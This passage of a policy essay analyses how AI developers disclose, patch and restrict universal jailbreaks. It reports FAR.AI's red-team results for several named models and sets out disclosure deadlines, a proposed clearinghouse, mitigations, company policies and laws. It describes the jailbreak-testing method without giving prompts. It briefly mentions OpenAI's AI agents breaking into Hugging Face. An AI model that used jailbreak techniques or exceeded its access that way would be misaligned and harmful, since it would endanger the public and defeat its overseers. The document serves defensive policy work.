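More detailed evidence comes from FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave runs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, public code and online forums. They combined these into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, and tried them on models from four companies in June and July 2026.

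The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each candidate jailbreak on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half, they tried 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

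| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Only a lower limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Only a lower limit |

More than three-quarters of the expert's candidate jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5, and almost half worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

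The researchers used an automatic grader to judge whether each attack had succeeded. When they checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the grader had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failed attacks as successes, so the true counts of successful attacks are probably higher. But they did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

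The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are impressive, but they don't rule out working jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%, at a 95% confidence level. The researchers counted more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 or more could work. They also didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more effective against strong safeguards. UK AISI's testers had broken GPT-5.6 in every round.

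FAR.AI also tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, so it isn't a complete outsider. That relationship doesn't easily explain its results, because Anthropic's model did equally well, but an independent replication would still be useful.

This test helps explain how a developer can patch known jailbreaks and remain vulnerable to them, though it does not give an age for any jailbreak. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. The rewritten techniques still worked on two of the four models. If a company blocks the wording of a Reddit post within a day, its patch time for that post looks excellent, but an attacker who understands the idea behind the post may be able to use it for months.

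Developers can close such gaps. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. The newer model did no better in the other four fields. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

### How software researchers came to set deadlines

People who find flaws in ordinary software have long had the same problem with companies that ignore them. If they stay silent, the company may never fix the flaw, but if they publish at once, attackers can use it before a fix exists. After a long struggle, researchers and software companies settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and waits for a limited period, called an embargo, before publishing.

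The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has helped coordinate the disclosure of security flaws since 1988. It accepts reports, contacts every affected company and publishes an advisory once fixes are available. No single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. According to Tech Brew, researchers typically allow 90 days for a fix before publishing their findings.

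Anthropic itself currently sets other organisations a 90-day deadline when it uses Claude to find flaws in their software, mostly open-source projects. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter targets for flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027.

| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | Publish after 30 days, or when a patch is out if that is sooner |
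| Any other flaw | Publish after 45 days, or when a patch is out if that is sooner |
| Fix under way as the deadline approaches | Allow 14 more days on request |
| Attackers already using the flaw | Allow 7 days, and perhaps 7 more |
| No reply within 15 days | Take the flaw to an outside coordinator and publish at the normal deadline |
| Patch released | Usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details |

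These are targets, and Anthropic reserves the right to depart from them, but they are far more specific than anything it has promised about jailbreaks of its own models. It expects volunteers who maintain free programs to respond to an attack within a week or two, yet it has given its own users no equivalent figure for a universal jailbreak that attackers are already using.

Under rules like these, Barton-Cooper would have taken the jailbreak to a coordinator by mid-November 2025 if xAI had not replied within 15 days. Even under the older 90-day limit, he could have published something by the end of January 2026. He and Gleave described the unanswered report in August, ten months after he sent it, without revealing the method.

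### Differences between software flaws and jailbreaks

A developer of a hosted model has a large advantage over a software company because its users don't have to install fixes. The developer can update its own servers and then the cloud platforms that offer the model. When a software company patches a program, its customers still have to install the new version, and many delay. Anthropic allows for this by waiting a month after a patch before it publishes details.

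Open-source maintainers also have fewer resources. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic. But a small project will struggle to handle dozens of sudden reports, which a company with hundreds of safety staff should be able to manage. Both differences suggest that deadlines for jailbreaks should be shorter than 90 days.

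Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier because a retrained classifier, unlike many software fixes, may still miss variants of the attack it was trained to stop. Anthropic's software rules allow publication as soon as a patch is out, but publishing a full jailbreak prompt then would give attackers a good starting point for new variants.

A published jailbreak may also work on models from other companies. Suppose a customer finds a paragraph that makes the assistants of four bookshops reveal the endings of detective novels. She tells all four shops. The first fixes the problem in three days, the second in ten and the third in 40, and the fourth never replies. If she waits for every shop to fix it before publishing, the fourth can keep her silent indefinitely. If she publishes the paragraph after 30 days, anyone can use it on the two shops that have not fixed the problem.

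Software researchers also face this problem when many products share a faulty component. They can often identify which products contain it, whereas someone with a jailbreak may have to try it on each model. Some of the affected models may be open-weight, in which case an embargo lasting until no model was vulnerable would never end.

It would be safer for the customer to wait 30 days and then announce that a universal jailbreak exists, when she told each shop about it, and which shops have fixed it, without publishing the paragraph itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose that confidentiality agreements continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers.

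Announcing a jailbreak without publishing the prompt puts less pressure on a company. A software firm that misses a disclosure deadline knows that attackers will soon have the details, but an AI developer would mainly risk embarrassment, which it might accept if it doesn't care about its safety reputation. The announcement would also tell attackers where to look, although FAR.AI's public ranking of Grok and Gemini already does so. Withholding the prompt is still the better choice for CBRN jailbreaks, because a single misuse could be catastrophic and a delay in embarrassing a company does much less harm.

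A 30-day limit on keeping a universal jailbreak secret would be reasonable. Anthropic has chosen the same period for serious flaws in other people's software, and it gives a developer enough time to retrain a classifier, test it and release it everywhere. If the fix required a redesign that took months, a general announcement on day 30 would still reveal little that helps an attacker.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

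At present each researcher has to negotiate all this alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take over most of the work:

- It would accept reports all year, after checking who the reporters are.
- It would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, with help from outside specialists.
- It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allows a reasonable period for a fix.
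- It would then help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by developers, and release figures on how often jailbreaks appear and how long each model's fixes took.

The proposal does not specify the length of the embargo. It suggests that published repair times could eventually give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines. Waiting for this data is sensible because a regulator who chose a limit today would be guessing. After a year of published repair times, the regulator would know whether developers normally fixed universal jailbreaks within seven days or none had done so.

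Average repair times could be misleading on their own. Suppose one developer receives reports of two universal jailbreaks in a year and takes 20 days to fix each, while another receives reports of 40 and fixes each in three days. The second has a much better average, but its jailbreaks stayed open for a total of 120 days, compared with 40 for the first. The clearinghouse should publish the number of jailbreaks next to the repair times. It should also count a jailbreak as fixed only when a retest confirms the fix on every affected product, or developers could improve their figures by declaring fixes early.

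Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, announced a paper in which 34 experts called for legal protection for researchers and shared systems for coordinating reports. FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration in July 2026, is a practical result of that work. Longpre and colleagues developed it in consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

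A reporter using FLARE-AI fills in one form with six required answers and up to 30 in all. The software suggests who should receive the report and puts it in a standard format that other computer systems can read. This could save a lot of effort, since Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimated in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher warning a dozen organisations might need a day or more to complete all their forms.

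FLARE-AI can send reports to the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate software fixes. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts will review these reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. That would add an experienced coordinator. But at its launch FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and no one is obliged to fix a flaw because a report was delivered. FLARE-AI also has no embargo of its own and does not measure repair times.

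Developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum also exchange information about vulnerabilities, which may include jailbreaks, under a March 2025 agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This could warn several developers quickly without disclosing anything to the public. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for public information on how much the exchange is used, and it gives outside researchers no way to enforce a deadline.

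The industry has already gone further for open-source software. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes Akrites, a project the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026 with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It gives important open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. Three leading AI developers have accepted common rules for flaws in other people's software, which makes it harder for them to argue that common rules for jailbreaks are unworkable.

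### Objections to the clearinghouse

A collection of unpatched jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger and designed FLARE-AI so that it does not store reports centrally. A clearinghouse could not do the same, because it would have to keep each jailbreak throughout the embargo to grade it and retest the fixes. It could reduce the risk by encrypting the prompts, giving few people access and deleting the prompts after a successful retest, but a single break-in could still expose working jailbreaks for every major model.

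Sending every report to many recipients also creates work for them. A large company can build software to read standard reports, but a small developer might receive just as many and have nobody to sort them. The clearinghouse could reproduce each jailbreak first and send developers only those that work on their own models. This would cost money and delay reports by hours or days, so the clearinghouse should send out reports of dangerous jailbreaks before it finishes testing them.

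People will also disagree about what belongs in the system. Moussouris, for instance, did not think Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues accept that any definition of a reportable flaw involves a judgement about how AI should behave. A clearinghouse could avoid many of these arguments by starting with universal jailbreaks for CBRN weapons, because nearly everyone agrees that the answers they produce are dangerous.

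The law could discourage both researchers and developers from working with a clearinghouse. Researchers may fear punishment for testing a model or possessing what it produced, and a clearinghouse can't grant them immunity. Developers may prefer not to receive a dated report of a universal jailbreak from an independent body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's written evidence of a risk might later help victims prove negligence. Legislators could address both concerns by protecting researchers who follow the rules and by making an ignored report worse evidence against a company than one it acted on promptly.

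Without such a law, participation would be voluntary, and the companies that most need outside pressure may be the least likely to join. If xAI didn't join, a clearinghouse could still send it a report, record any failure to answer and publish that fact when the embargo ended. The researcher would no longer have to press the company alone, but the jailbreak would keep working until the company decided to fix it.

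## What happens when a fix takes longer than promised

A clearinghouse can embarrass a slow developer, but only the companies that run the model can stop people from using a jailbreak. If a patch is late, they must either leave the jailbreak usable or restrict the model. The restrictions range from changing a classifier's settings to closing the model to everyone.

### Six ways to limit the harm

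The times in the table are rough estimates. They assume that the company has built and tested the necessary controls in advance.

| Measure | What it stops | Main cost | How soon it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifiers | Attempts that already look slightly suspicious | More harmless requests blocked | Within hours |
| Heavier monitoring and bans | Repeated use by the same person | Computing power, staff time, wrongful bans | Hours after the first harmful answer |
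| A weaker model for risky topics | Help that only the stronger model can give | Worse answers for specialists | Within hours |
| Verified users only | Anonymous attackers | Other customers lose access | Hours for people already vetted, weeks for others |
| Switching off a feature | Jailbreaks that depend on the feature | Products built on it stop working | Within hours |
| Withdrawing the model | All use of the hosted model | Every customer loses it | Within hours |

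A developer can lower a classifier's threshold without retraining anything. This works if jailbroken exchanges still score a little higher than ordinary ones. If a jailbreak disguises an exchange so well that it scores no higher than ordinary ones, a threshold low enough to block it would block them too. Refusals can also increase quickly as the threshold falls. Anthropic's refusal rate on live traffic was about 0.05% in January 2026, or 500 refusals per million requests. A threshold that raised the rate to 1% would produce 10,000 per million.

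A developer could also keep a more powerful classifier in reserve. Anthropic said in 2025 that the classifiers it used in its products were smaller than those in its public challenge, and that it aimed for fewer false positives. It listed "more sophisticated and resource-intensive" classifiers among its possible responses to jailbreaks that are hard to patch. Running a larger classifier for a few weeks would use more computing power and might slow down answers, but it could block fewer harmless requests than setting a very low threshold on the smaller one.

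Heavier monitoring doesn't prevent the first harmful answer, but it can catch someone who keeps asking. Suppose reviewers have a 10% chance of noticing each harmful exchange and ban the account whenever they do. A hacker who needs a single answer has a 90% chance of escaping notice, while someone who needs 36 answers for a weapons project has about a 2% chance. That person could keep opening new accounts but would lose three or four on average. Monitoring can also take a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI introduced that monitoring after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a system for catching jailbreaks might need more or less computing power.

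Sending questions on risky topics to a weaker model limits what someone can get from a successful jailbreak. The bookshop could pass every question about detective novels to an older assistant trained only on their back covers. A customer with the magic paragraph could trick that assistant and still not learn who the murderer was. But rerouting questions achieves little if the weaker model is capable enough to help, as Claude Opus 4.8 was with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

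Limiting access to verified users keeps out anyone unwilling to be identified, though an attacker can still steal a verified user's password or access key. OpenAI limited access this way in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding and attacking software flaws, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. At first only a few vetted customers could use it, and OpenAI planned to expand access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work. A company that already has a list of approved users can restrict a jailbroken model to them within hours, but vetting new customers takes longer. When Anthropic considers exempting a customer from its classifiers, staff manually check whether the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and protects its information well.

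Some jailbreaks need a particular feature, such as the ability to run code or work through a long task without supervision. The developer can stop these jailbreaks by switching that feature off, and the model can still answer ordinary questions. Turning off long unsupervised tasks would also make hackers do more of the work by hand. But many businesses pay for those features, and their own products may break without warning.

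Withdrawing the model ends all use of it, including by people defending against attacks, while an attacker can still try another company's model.

Stricter thresholds, heavier monitoring and using a weaker model all depend on software recognising that an exchange is risky, or at least about a risky topic. If a jailbreak hides the topic completely, all three of these milder measures may fail. The other three measures work even if the developer can't detect the jailbreak in use. Before choosing a measure, staff should test the reported jailbreak against it. The test may take only minutes if the reporter supplied the prompt.

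### What companies have promised to do

Most companies' safety policies cover when to release a model in more detail than what to do if its safeguards later fail. For each company, the table quotes the wording closest to a duty to restrict or withdraw a model. The quotations come from Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Those for the other four companies come from policies excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Those four companies may have changed their policies since.

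| Company | Operative words | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "take appropriate corrective action within 30 days" | A change could materially weaken its case for the safeguards |
| OpenAI, preparedness | "validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards" | Evidence suggests that safeguards are not working as expected |
| OpenAI, governance | "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | The remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
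| Google | mitigations "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" | After release |
| Meta | "we will stop development" | A model poses a critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate |
| Microsoft | "informing decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | An assessment finds a dangerous capability |
| Amazon | "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | A model crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities |
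| xAI | "procedures that xAI may utilize" | Managing risk in general |

None of these passages requires a company to restrict or withdraw a released model by a particular date. Anthropic's passage includes a date, but the "appropriate" action could be anything from a new filter to a withdrawal. In 2025, Anthropic listed extra filters, heavier classifiers, changes to the bounty and better infrastructure as examples of possible responses. The list did not include limiting access to the model or withdrawing it. Anthropic would consider stronger defences if it saw "excessive public exploits", but it did not define how many would be excessive.

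In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it can pause development or take similar measures even when the policy doesn't require it. This helps employees argue for a pause, but it doesn't give outsiders a commitment they can hold the company to.

OpenAI promises a review if its safeguards fail. The review goes to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises the company's leadership, which then decides what to do. The group tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is reasonable because an unnecessarily broad restriction hurts customers without making anyone safer, but it doesn't establish what happens if the targeted measures fail.

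OpenAI also promises not to deploy highly capable models until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It writes that the safeguards must be in place before deployment, so leaving a universal jailbreak unfixed after release would break this promise only on the strained reading that a company deploys a model anew each day it keeps the model on sale.

OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI had also paused some internal training and held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI has thus made large sacrifices for safety before a release. However, its safety reviews decide whether a model may advance to the next stage, and customers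 find jailbreaks after a model has passed the last review.

One practice in OpenAI's governance framework could fill this gap. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for doing so might no longer hold. If OpenAI listed a universal jailbreak left unfixed for more than ten days as one of those conditions, missing that deadline would automatically reopen the decision to offer the model.

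Google lists jailbreak patching and user verification among the safeguards it may use. If one of its models poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities, which it could do without restricting the model.

METR found that nine of the 12 policies, including those of all seven companies in the table, contain commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. A jailbreak found after release exposes a weakness in safeguards the developer had already judged ready. The companies have planned much less carefully for this than for an unexpectedly capable model.

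### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI set deadlines for reporting incidents, not for repairing jailbreaks.

| Law | Does a universal jailbreak without known harm count as an incident? | Deadline for reporting an incident | Deadline for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | No | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No number of days |
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
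| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | 72 hours | None |

California's law, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, such as a death caused by the theft of a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A customer tricking a model into explaining how to make a weapon doesn't fit any of the four unless harm follows.

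California's law could still make repair promises enforceable. As METR's excerpts show, it requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that included a ten-day patch deadline in its framework would be legally bound to meet it. OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet the law's requirement, but the section on incident response mentions deadlines only for reports to the authorities. The law may even discourage repair promises, because a company that makes one voluntarily risks a penalty for breaking it.

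New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted a critical failure of a model's technical controls as an incident if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might have qualified. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, so it probably doesn't cover an unexploited jailbreak.

The EU's law also defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure, but it comes closest to imposing a duty to repair. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to offer a model only while they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks become unacceptable, they have to act, which can mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The European Commission can also ask a provider to take such steps and fine one that refuses.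 These rules could apply to a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm. However, they set no limit on how many days a dangerous jailbreak may stay usable, and the company is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's proposal for US federal rules goes further than California's on some points but would change little for jailbreaks. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends that developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents includes the theft of model weights even if no harm results, but excludes jailbreaks that cause no harm. Anthropic also wants developers to regularly test their security by attacking their own systems, and to report their progress on repairs to a government agency. This requirement covers stolen weights, trade secrets, infrastructure and insiders, but not the filters that stop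 misuse.

Under the same proposal, an agency could act if a risk assessment found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. In extreme cases, the agency could require the developer to restrict a model already in use. But developers would publish these assessments only every six months, so a jailbreak could stay open for two months and be fixed before the next assessment.

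There is a case for keeping jailbreaks out of the reporting laws. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near-misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reporting, because overly broad duties would make serious reports harder to spot. FAR.AI's tests support this concern, since 385 of an expert's 500 candidate jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5. If xAI had to report each one, officials would learn little from the later reports. The Forum also warns against letting voluntary sharing trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less.

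A narrower duty could avoid both problems by requiring developers to report only those universal jailbreaks that remain unfixed, say, 14 days after an outsider reported them. Developers would have to explain each delay, but those that fix jailbreaks quickly would have almost nothing to file. Officials would learn about exactly those jailbreaks that might require a restriction.

### Three rules for a late fix

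Suppose a developer wants to decide in advance what will happen if a patch is late. It could adopt one of three rules.

Under a fixed deadline, the developer might promise to patch a universal jailbreak within seven days of receiving a report. If it misses the deadline, it automatically sends all requests in the affected field to a weaker model until the patch passes a retest. Because nobody has to approve the restriction, a manager worried about revenue can't postpone it.

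A risk trigger is based on estimated danger rather than a number of days. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of them from UK AISI, describe how this could work in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A hypothetical developer has testers try to evade its safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. It then uses an "uplift model" to estimate how much that effort would deter misuse. The tests continue after release, so the developer can update its risk estimate and respond when the risk rises.

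A much simplified version with invented figures shows how such an estimate could become a time limit. Suppose a model adds 0.2% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe while its safeguards hold, and would add 6% if a universal jailbreak were open all year. The developer will accept at most 1%. If jailbreaks are open for d days in the year, the added chance is roughly:

0.2% × (365 − d)/365 + 6% × d/365

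This stays below 1% for up to 50 days a year. A developer that used 45 of them on one difficult repair would have five left for the rest of the year. Once those ran out, it would have to restrict the model whenever a jailbreak was unfixed. The limit also counts the days from several short jailbreaks together, which separate deadlines for each jailbreak would not do.

The limit depends on uncertain risk estimates. If the yearly risk with an open jailbreak is 20% rather than 6%, the limit falls from 50 days to 14. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet make confident numerical statements about this kind of risk. Comparing estimates over time might still help a developer, since a sudden fall in the effort needed to evade the safeguards is a warning even if the absolute risk is uncertain.

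Judging by their published policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now handle jailbreaks case by case, with managers choosing a response to each one. Managers can then consider circumstances that no rule covers, but they can also keep finding reasons to wait.

### Hasty and narrow patches

A fixed deadline gives a developer an incentive to release something by the seventh day, even a patch that blocks only the reported wording. The incentive is stronger if missing the deadline leads to a costly restriction.

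A developer can reduce this temptation by deciding in advance what counts as a patch. For example, it could keep the restriction in place until the patch stops nearly all of several hundred jailbreak variants that the engineers have not seen. Ideally, someone outside the repair team would run the test, because engineers working late on the seventh day are poor judges of their own patch.

A risk trigger handles narrow patches better in principle. If testers can get round a patch within an hour, the estimated effort needed for a jailbreak hardly changes, and neither does the estimated risk, so the developer gains nothing by releasing the patch. But a thorough search for ways round a patch can take days, and the developer would need to restrict the model while it waited for the result.

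Case-by-case judgement lets managers wait a few more days for a broad patch when a narrow one would be useless. It also lets them accept the narrow patch and announce that the problem is solved.

### Disputes over severity

When deadlines depend on severity, people can argue about how severe a jailbreak is, as Anthropic and the US government did over Fable 5. A fixed deadline helps only if it starts before that argument is settled. The developer could impose a mild restriction as soon as staff reproduce the jailbreak, so that the two sides only have to settle whether a stronger one follows.

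Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation suggests that, to guard against abuse of power, an agency might have to ask a court before imposing remedies. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, temporary remedies could apply at once but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. A developer could usefully copy this without any new law. For example, an automatic restriction might end after 14 days unless an independent reviewer renewed it. Both the developer and anyone who thought the jailbreak was dangerous would then have a reason to give the reviewer good evidence quickly.

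The reviewer would need a narrow question, such as how a hacking jailbreak scores on capability gain, because lawyers could argue for months over whether a jailbreak is serious. Testers with access to several models can answer the narrow question within days.

With a risk trigger, people would argue about the uplift model's assumptions, including how many attackers exist and how many would give up, rather than about a rating. At least they would have to write those assumptions down, so others could see which one made the difference. Case-by-case judgement handles these disputes worst, because the developer and its critics may be using different standards without realising it.

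### Harm to legitimate users

Restrictions mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong, and the total disruption depends on how many people are affected and for how long. If a model has a million daily users and 2% of them ask about biology, sending biology questions to a weaker model affects 20,000 people a day, while withdrawing the model affects all one million. Fifty days of the narrow restriction cause about as much disruption as one day of withdrawal, if each person loses equally. They probably lose less under the narrow restriction, since they still get an answer.

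An automatic rule should therefore begin with a narrow measure and become stricter only the longer the repair takes. A developer might tighten its classifier within hours, switch to a weaker model after seven days and limit answers on the affected subject to verified users after 30. Hacking would need an earlier switch to the weaker model than biology, because one answer about hacking can be enough to do harm. The schedule would give engineers several chances to finish before the restrictions became severe.

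A more difficult objection is that automatic rules can be abused. If a rule restricts the model seven days after every confirmed universal jailbreak, a rival or an activist could keep the model restricted by finding and reporting a new one each week. Well-meaning testers could have the same effect. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, so a strict automatic rule might have forced OpenAI to restrict that model's hacking abilities for as long as it was on sale.

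One could defend the rule by arguing that if skilled attackers can always jailbreak the model within a day, its hacking abilities should never have been available to anonymous users. But UK AISI has special access and may find jailbreaks that almost no one else could. Perhaps the model should be restricted automatically only when a jailbreak is public, when the developer's logs show that someone is using it, or when testers without special access have reproduced it. If UK AISI reported a jailbreak privately, the developer would still have to patch it promptly, but the report alone wouldn't restrict the model.

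This exception would leave the handling of secret jailbreaks to judgement. The drawback is that an attacker might know the same method, but the exception avoids punishing a developer for inviting skilled people to test its model.

### Competitors who promise nothing

A company that restricts its model loses customers to companies that don't, and attackers can switch too. If a jailbroken rival model gives them the same help, the restriction may do little for public safety. This is the best argument against a promise made by one company alone, and both OpenAI and Google have written versions of it into their policies.

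OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm this, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google's version is looser. When judging how much risk a release adds, Google may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected.

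Google's reasoning can become circular when applied to late fixes. Suppose two companies each have a model with an open universal jailbreak. Each reasons that fixing its own would achieve little, because attackers could use the other company's model. Each is correct about the effect of acting alone, but both jailbreaks stay open, and the public would be much safer if both companies acted. OpenAI's condition that it must remain the more protective company makes this reasoning harder to use, because two companies can't both meet that condition by doing nothing.

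The argument is also weaker for the most capable model on the market. If that model gives help that no other can, attackers who lose access to it have no equally good substitute. Its developer therefore has the strongest reason to promise a restriction, even if its rivals promise nothing. It also has the most to lose commercially, at least until a competitor catches up.

A company could commit unconditionally to the mild measures, such as stricter classifiers, which affect few customers. It could promise the severe ones only where its model gives attackers substantially more help than they can get elsewhere. To prevent the circular reasoning, it should compare the help its model gives with what other models provide when their safeguards work, and ignore help that depends on jailbreaks their developers have not yet fixed.

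A law would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, because every covered company would face the same deadline. But attackers could still use some models that the deadline wouldn't affect. Anthropic's proposed duties would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so they might not cover a smaller company with a capable model. A repair deadline also can't help with a model whose weights anyone can download.
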